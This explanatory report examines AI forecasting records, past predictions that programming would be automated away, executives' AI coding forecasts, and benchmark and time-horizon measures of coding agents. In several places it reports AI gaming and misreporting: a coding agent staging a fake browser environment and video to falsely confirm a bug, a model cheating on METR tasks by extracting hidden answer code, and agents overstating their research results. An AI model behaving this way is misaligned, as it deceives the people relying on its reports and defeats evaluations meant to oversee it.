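Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and on both tests in the table most other people's forecasts were lower than Todd's. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

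The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. When Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that mathematics would progress rapidly, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

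Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would slow halfway back to the old trend, but the faster pace continued. He also misread small gains on benchmarks. When a score grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but early progress looks negligible because the S-curve starts out flat.

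Some forecasters also started from old figures. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked people to predict the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. The organisers told them the record was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent.

Todd's results are good evidence that these forecasters underestimated AI's abilities in this period, but much weaker evidence about replacement, because the table covers test scores, revenue and use at work, not jobs. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on output or employment by now, and he says they were right.

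The misses are also not independent. If AI progress is faster than expected, scores on mathematics, programming and long tasks will all be higher than forecast, so five misses may be little more evidence than one. Earlier forecasters may even have expected too much progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of this.

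A different set of forecasts gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had come true. The failures included the claims that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for loudness are weak evidence about the average forecast, but they show that Todd's finding does not extend to every bold claim. Loud claims are often about replacement, while LEAP's questions mostly were not.

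Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario was largely right about technology, including the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, but its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Whether AI replaces an occupation depends on employers, customers and laws as well as on the models, so a good record of predicting test scores only partly supports a forecast about jobs.

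Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also concedes in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the lead was two months at most.

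### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has kept one of the few long public records of a sceptic's forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight, so that people could "hold me to whether I turn out to be right or wrong" (Brooks, 2018). He promised to review them every year until 2050 and has never changed their wording. In 2026 he judged that they had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic.

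Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He was right that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, as their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He was also right that no robot would soon help old people with several tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. He was wrong to expect commercial flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

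A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the technology arrives before the given date. Most ambitious technologies are late, so a forecaster can build up a good record this way without knowing much about any of them. Brooks's record is still useful evidence about his critics, because in 2018 many people thought his dates absurdly pessimistic. He collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. These forecasts largely depended on the same technology, so, like Todd's misses, they are closer to one failure than to eighteen.

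When Brooks wrote his list, Bitcoin was trading above $12,000, and he nearly predicted when it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject. That was wise, but a published record never includes the bad predictions that a forecaster decided not to make.

Brooks scored his predictions about deep learning too generously. In 2018 he predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be writing that the era of deep learning was over, and that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. He was right about the timing, and right that researchers would already have published the key idea. But language models are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same review, so AI had not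 moved beyond deep learning. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that large language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Three and a half years later, two companies that sell them were taking in $100 billion a year.

Brooks also made no prediction about one success in the third subject on his list, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calls that growth rate, 38 percent a year, very high for any complex technology.

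### Driverless taxis

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. On 1 January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He put the prediction in his "hemming and hawing" category rather than counting it as a miss, because the cars sometimes need help from remote staff.

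But Brooks now counts services like Waymo's towards his 50-city prediction. He should apply the same definition to the 2032 prediction but has not. Doing so would make that prediction wrong by about eight years.

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). By the company's analysis, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

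Driverless taxis are therefore a success, but they came years later than the industry had promised. A 2017 prediction that the public would ride across a big city with nobody in the driver's seat has come true. Human drivers still give the great majority of rides, so robots have not replaced taxi drivers as predicted. The prediction that ordinary owners would send their own cars out to earn money as driverless taxis has not come true either, although Brooks recalls that the prospect persuaded many Tesla buyers to pay for the software in advance.

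## Predictions that programmers would no longer be needed

People have predicted the end of programming almost since programming began. In the early 1950s programmers wrote machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. To calculate A + B × C, a programmer told the machine to load B, multiply it by C, add A and store the result, and had to remember where each number was in a tiny memory.

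### FORTRAN and COBOL

*Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques*, notes for a 1954 summer course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists eight steps in preparing a program: analysing the problem, planning, coding, typing, testing, debugging, running the program and analysing the results. The notes class coding, typing and debugging as routine work that a computer could in principle take over. People called this "automatic programming".

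In 1954, a team at IBM began work on FORTRAN, a language in which a scientist could write a formula almost as in mathematics and have a compiler translate it into machine code. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes the aim as a computer that would "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, "but without the errors". Preparing a problem made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving it. When the project began, the team expected FORTRAN to virtually eliminate coding and debugging, and to cut the total cost by more than half.

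IBM released FORTRAN to every owner of its 704 computer in April 1957. A year and a half later Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, estimated that it was producing more than half the new instructions at some sixty sites and had cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter. John Backus led the FORTRAN team, so he had a reason to make a generous estimate, but the trend he described continued. Compilers now produce nearly all machine code, and very few programmers write any.

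Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, describes two opposite mistakes that people made in those years. Some sellers gave talks suggesting that their systems had "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user", but the systems did tedious clerical work and had a long list of exceptions. Meanwhile, many programmers had come to see themselves as a priesthood and thought it a foolish dream that a machine could write an efficient program. They ignored a working compiler that Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. It made programs run ten times slower, which seemed to prove the programmers right. Three years later, FORTRAN's programs could compete with hand-written ones and often beat them.

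People next hoped that computer users would write their own programs. COBOL, a business language from 1959, has instructions such as MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY, which an accountant can read. A review of Nathan Ensmenger's history of the profession in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) describes a plan in which scientists would use FORTRAN, business people would use COBOL, and neither would need the "computer boys". But an accountant who can read that line still has to decide what the program should do when someone works overtime, leaves in the middle of the month or types a letter where the hours should be. Writing COBOL became a full-time job for programmers.

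The United States had no programmers in 1945. By 1967 it had at least 100,000, and industry observers thought it needed 50,000 more immediately, according to Ensmenger's website The Computer Boys. Some companies could not find experienced programmers however much they offered. A tool that cuts the labour in each program to a quarter reduces employment only if people want less than four times as many programs, and they evidently wanted far more.

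### Programs without programmers

The shortage of programmers encouraged the next round of predictions. In the early 1980s the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, which argued that computers were multiplying too fast for the supply of programmers, so users would have to build most applications themselves. In 1981 a British company released The Last One, a program that asked its user questions and wrote a program in the language BASIC from the answers. The name was a boast that nobody would need to write another program. Later in the decade companies bought CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which generated code from diagrams. In the 2010s vendors made the same promise about no-code products, which let people assemble websites and simple applications by dragging pieces around a screen.

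| Tool | Promise | Work that mostly disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | The computer does the coding | Writing scientific programs in machine code |
| COBOL | Business people write their own programs | Writing business programs in machine code |
| Tools of the kind Martin recommended | Users build most applications | Writing a new program for each report or calculation |
| The Last One | Nobody writes another program | None |
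| CASE tools | Diagrams replace code | Typing some of the repetitive parts |
| No-code products | Anyone can build an application | Writing simple websites by hand |

Martin's prediction about users came closest to being right. Millions of people who don't call themselves programmers write formulas in spreadsheets. Yet the number of American programmers grew from about 100,000 in 1967 to well over a million. When a tool took over a task, programmers moved on to larger programs. The Last One could write only the kinds of program that its questions allowed for. A CASE diagram precise enough to generate a whole program took about as much thought as writing the program.

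### What technology executives have predicted about AI

The best-known recent prediction comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He made it on 10 March 2025 in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published the transcript. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

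Amodei added that a programmer would still have to specify the conditions, decide the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still did those tasks. He thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" too, but gave no date.

Retellings left out much of this. Fortune (2025) quoted him correctly in an article that opened with thousands of lost jobs, but the caption under his photograph replaced "may" with a flat statement that AI would be writing all code within a year.

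In January 2026, press accounts again went further than Amodei's own words. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs" (software engineers) do "end to end" (Rahul M, 2026, *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*). Three days later, a Fortune (2026) commentary reported him as saying that software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. IBTimes UK went further still with the headline *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*.

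Amodei complained about this soon afterwards in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He set out a series of claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code, and then all of them. The next is that it does 90 percent of engineers' whole tasks, including testing and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers could find new work at a higher level. The strongest claim is that companies need 90 percent fewer engineers. Amodei said he expected this to happen but did not say when.

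Other predictions are vaguer. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that Christian Klein, the chief executive of SAP, Europe's largest software company, said in June 2026 that "there is a chance that in three to four years" there will be "no one developing software inside SAP any more". Klein thinks SAP will need more data scientists and "product managers who can vibe code", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. This is close to the plan for COBOL. If those product managers spend their days specifying, testing and correcting software, SAP will mostly have renamed the developer's job. Klein also had investors to consider, since SAP's shares had fallen 34 percent that year, partly because of fears that AI could copy its products.

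*Will AI Replace Programmers?* (Hein, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said programming may soon become obsolete. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a widely read essay that called software engineers "the first domino", with all other knowledge work to follow. *Will AI replace coders* (Vredenburgh and Wong, 2026) objects that such posts often come with little or no evidence and no economic model that anyone could dispute. As reported in these sources, neither prediction includes a date or a way to measure whether it has come true.

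### Scoring the predictions

The deadline for Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of the code was 10 September 2025 at the latest. He said "the code" without limiting it to one company, and on that reading he was clearly wrong. When The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but no survey from that autumn put the figure close to 90 percent.

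Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's prediction charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. About seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI was writing around 50 percent of merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase), though a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Including scripts that were run once and discarded would bring the overall figure closer to 90 percent, but few people count those.

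Redwood reads "three to six months" as giving roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months. A forecaster who gives accurate odds of 65 percent will still be wrong about a third of the time, so the miss alone is not very embarrassing. Redwood objects more to what Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that autumn. He said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and only when pressed said that he meant many teams, "not uniformly".

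Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had not edited a line by hand for more than two months and that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Cherny was promoting his own product, and his figure did not come from an audit. If it is roughly right, Anthropic passed the predicted 90 percent less than five months late and reached "essentially all" within the predicted twelve months.

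Elsewhere the share was lower. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The broadest survey is JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about their previous month's work. On average, they said agents had written about 47 percent of their code without help, while they had written 38 percent with some AI assistance and 27 percent with none. The figures add up to 112 percent because people chose from ranges. Scaled to 100, they become 42, 34 and 24 percent, so AI's share is 76 percent even if all the assisted code is counted as AI's.

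These figures average individual developers' shares of AI-written code, but the prediction was about the share of code overall. Suppose one developer writes 1,000 lines a month by hand and another gets 9,000 from an agent. The average of their AI shares is 50 percent, but AI wrote 90 percent of the lines. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, could therefore be right that AI was generating at least 90 percent of new lines by March 2026. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

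| Prediction | Falls due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong: about half at Anthropic in October 2025, and less elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Roughly true at Anthropic, false for most developers |
| Amodei: a model "might" do most or all of engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI can do coding from end to end | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Not yet due |
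| Klein: "a chance" of no developers at SAP | June 2029 to June 2030 | Not yet due |
| Musk: programming may soon be obsolete | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Shumer: engineers are the first domino | No date | Cannot be scored |

Forecasters who say "may", "might" or "a chance" can never be proved wrong. If Klein thinks the chance is 10 percent, SAP could employ 20,000 developers in 2030 without contradicting him. The Davos prediction is also ambiguous, because a model "doing" engineers' work could mean that it is able to do the work or that companies use it to do so. By January 2027, models could easily be able to do the work without companies using them for it.

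### Why the share of code says little about jobs

Patel objected to counting lines because compilers already write all of them, if machine instructions are included. By Amodei's first measure, FORTRAN had taken over half of programming by 1958.

AI can also write a high share of the code while raising output only modestly. For example, an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write 100, while an agent adds 900 that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as test pages and small tools for her own use. AI now writes 90 percent of her code. But if each extra line is worth a tenth of one of hers, her output has risen from 100 lines to the equivalent of 190, or 1.9 times.

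METR (2026), the organisation that timed programmers in 2025, has tried to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code the company produces. One version of the calculation, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. METR warns that this may be too high, because AI's code may be more than twice as long as a person's for the same purpose, and some of it may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. In its own document on its Mythos model, Anthropic, where AI writes almost every line of code, puts the overall speed-up of its research and development "well short of" two.

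### The argument from past hype

Many people who doubt these predictions point to earlier claims that a technology would replace an established practice, which turned out to be exaggerated. They reason that the claim about AI and programmers will probably turn out to be exaggerated too, because it is the same sort of claim, made by the same sort of people.

*Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train* (Karpf, 2022) is an early comparison of AI with 3D printing, virtual reality, cryptocurrency projects and free online university courses, all of which technologists had promised would change everything. In it, David Karpf, who studies the politics of the internet, criticizes a March 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Will AI go the 3d printing way?* (2025), Rushabh Mehta, who runs the software company Frappe, applies the comparison to software. He quotes a disappointed veteran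 of the 3D printing business and suspects that AI will bring "more an incremental change than a revolutionary one".

The earlier predictions were partly right. FORTRAN's makers promised that a machine would do the coding, and it did. The mistake was to conclude that programmers would therefore no longer be needed, which Backus's team never claimed. Some of Altman's forecasts were also right. He wrote that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and by March 2026 chatbots were doing both for millions of people. Karpf had dismissed GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as useful only as material for articles about how remarkable it was.

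The record is also subject to a selection effect. Suppose that five waves of tools, from FORTRAN to no-code, each failed to get rid of programmers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14 percent. But the rule treats the waves as repeated trials with the same chance of success, and an occupation can disappear only once. Every occupation that still exists, even one about to vanish, has outlived all earlier predictions of its end. An American farmer in 1915 could have pointed out that neither railways nor steam engines had got rid of the horse, though tractors later replaced it on farms.

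Whether AI belongs with the earlier cases depends on why those cases failed. The Last One failed because its users could ask only for what its menus offered. COBOL users still needed programmers because every detail had to be stated exactly. An agent accepts an imprecise request, guesses the missing details, runs the result and corrects it. In the terms of the 1954 course notes, compilers took over the coding and some of the debugging, while agents now also do the typing, the trying out and part of the planning. Someone still has to analyse the problem and judge whether the answer is good. The argument from past hype would be much stronger if it focused on those two steps.

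### How AI resembles crypto and 3D printing

All three technologies attracted a lot of investment and produced impressive prototypes, and the loudest forecasts for each came from people selling the product. Mehta describes software as having a first 90 percent that goes quickly and "the other 90%" that takes a very long time. One engineer told him that he could build a feature in two hours and then spend two weeks debugging it. Similarly, a 3D-printed part can look finished but snap between its layers.

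But AI is used far more widely than cryptocurrency. About 2 percent of American adults paid for something with cryptocurrency in 2025. In JetBrains's survey, one professional developer in five used AI for all their code, and over half wrote less than a fifth of their code by hand. Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The 3D printing market, by comparison, took thirteen years to grow elevenfold.

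AI has also improved faster by measures that outsiders can check. Vredenburgh and Wong cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every six months. Bitcoin's design limits payments, and that limit has barely changed in a decade. Karpf granted that the AI companies had "some actual stuff" to point to, whereas cryptocurrency projects and the metaverse had only marketing. He thought AI might soon do a lot of entry-level coding and shrink the software industry.

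AI programming differs from 3D printing mainly in its costs. 3D printing lost to moulding on all but short runs because it saved the cost of a mould but made each part more expensive. A program, like a mould, costs a lot to make but has to be made only once, and copying it costs almost nothing. AI lowers the cost of writing a program without changing the cost of copying it, so writing it by hand doesn't become cheaper as the number of copies grows. Every customer can also use a better model on the day it is released, while a factory has to buy a better printer. But running an AI agent costs money for each task, and a hard task can cost more than paying a person to do it.

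### The reply

People who compare AI programming to crypto and 3D printing have a stronger case with 3D printing. They point out that it also worked and is still growing, and that the mistake was to assume that what the machine could make determined what factories would do. Vredenburgh and Wong call this jumping from a model's capabilities to its effect on work. Their example is virtual reality, which technology leaders once presented as the next great tool for offices. Wong's job at Meta is selling its headsets to businesses. They blame the slow uptake partly on uncomfortable, expensive headsets, but also on uncertain returns, difficulty connecting the headsets to existing systems, and staff who never got used to them.

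There is good evidence that something similar is happening with code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms using 300 million events from their engineering records, and used differences in when the firms adopted AI to separate its effect from other changes. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before the company accepts it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back more changes. Patel made the same complaint from a customer's point of view, asking Amodei where all the new software was.

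Amodei answered that the effect would be very fast but not instant, because a company has to change its security permissions, rewrite old checking software and get its lawyers to agree. He said Anthropic's customers were adopting its tools faster than large companies usually adopt anything, though individual developers and start-ups were months ahead of them. This explanation is reasonable, and it fits the tractor better than the 3D printer, but it doesn't settle how much of the delay is temporary. Better agents will shorten the delay if reviewing is slow because agents write careless code, but they will help much less if it is slow because companies want a person who can be held responsible. One database manager told Vredenburgh's research project that "the ultimate output is my responsibility", and better models alone will not relieve her of it.

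## What AI can do in programming

A coding agent consists of a language model, which can only read and write text, and a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. Suppose an online shop charges customers twice for delivery when they use a voucher, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault.

1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of commands it can use, such as searching files, editing them and running programs.
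2. The model writes a command that searches the shop's code for "delivery". The scaffold runs it and returns the matching lines, and the model asks for the most promising files.
3. The model writes a test, a short program that places an order with a voucher and checks the delivery charge. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the fault.
4. The model edits the code and the scaffold runs the test again. If it still fails, the error message becomes part of the next attempt.
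5. When the new test and all the old ones pass, the model writes a summary and the agent submits the change.

The loop may run for hours. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs agents keep notes in files and hand parts of the work to other agents.

The summary a coding agent writes at the end of a task can be false. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) recalls asking OpenAI's Codex agent in 2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change, said a test had confirmed it, and supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the steps by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

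### Benchmarks that run tests

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a set of tasks and score it on which results pass tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 does this for command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on it in June 2026, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, though OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. In July, the model scored 67.2 on CursorBench, ranking fourth of 28 models, and 56.1 on SciCode, a set of problems from scientific research, ranking seventh of 69, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

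Such scores rank models, but they are a poor guide to which jobs a company could hand over to them. A model that passes two-thirds of a benchmark may have failed every long task in it. Tests also miss faults, and a programmer reviewing the code might reject it even if it passes them all.

### Time horizons

METR, the organisation that timed programmers in 2025, measures difficulty in human time instead. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as the tasks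 get longer:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b,

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the odds are even. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which they are four to one. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

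Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the figures that stood in METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
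| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.6. With that value, the formula predicts that the model will succeed on 60 percent of six-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. The curve is so flat that a few more successes on long tasks would move the horizon by many hours, which is why the model's range runs from 5 to 61 hours.

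The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and forecasters have underestimated its growth. In January 2026, when the record 50 percent horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in early March. That month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

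### What is wrong with the time horizon

METR's set of tasks has become too easy for recent models. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The results have also become sensitive to the statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake in March, its time-horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent.

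Cheating is a worse problem. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's 50 percent horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it excludes them. METR considers none of these estimates robust. On tasks longer than eight hours, its reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes by various models illegitimate.

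How long the tasks take people is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

Difficulty also does not rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling of the time horizon made progress look faster than it was while models were in the easy range, but it no longer does.

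In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and note in the full title that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Earlier that month METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with a verifiable answer, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

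### Programs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading 1,000 lines every working day would need 68 years to finish it, but people need only check that the short statement of the theorem correctly expresses the hypothesis.

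Five days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The first version was more than 220 times as long, but Lean accepted both because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Length matters little for a proof that nobody will edit, but a company would have a serious problem if it had to maintain 17 million lines of code when 76,000 were enough.

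Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games have a similar check. A published game contains only machine instructions, so they write source code, compile it and compare the result with the original file. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026) reports that AI was doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the automatic comparison makes the job suitable for agents. Programmers have also used AI to clone Adobe and Microsoft Office products, where no exact comparison is available, and those clones only mostly work.

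Automatic checks help AI both in training and in use. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can score far more attempts than people could. This has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Sawicki (2026) points out in *6 Reasons Why Programming Is Especially Exposed to AI Automation* that an agent in use can make mistakes and try again without a person watching.

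Suppose an agent writes a working program in one attempt out of ten. In 30 independent attempts, it has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of writing at least one that works, and a perfect check would find it. Without a check, the developer can't tell which of the 30 programs work. If the check wrongly passes one bad program in 20, the first program to pass works only 69 percent of the time (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)).

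Repeated attempts at a task are not really independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could therefore raise its success rate to about two-thirds at most.

### Where agents fell short

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a test of whether models could invent a way of training AI as good as a recent one that people had devised. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. Experiments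 can measure the gain from a training method, so the models could check their ideas, but evidently they also needed a good idea to check.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without such a number. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, money for computing and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would. One gave it 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

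The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

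Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold reproduced nearly all the failures, so the scaffold probably didn't cause them. Newer models have come out since.

In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

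### Benchmarks and ordinary work

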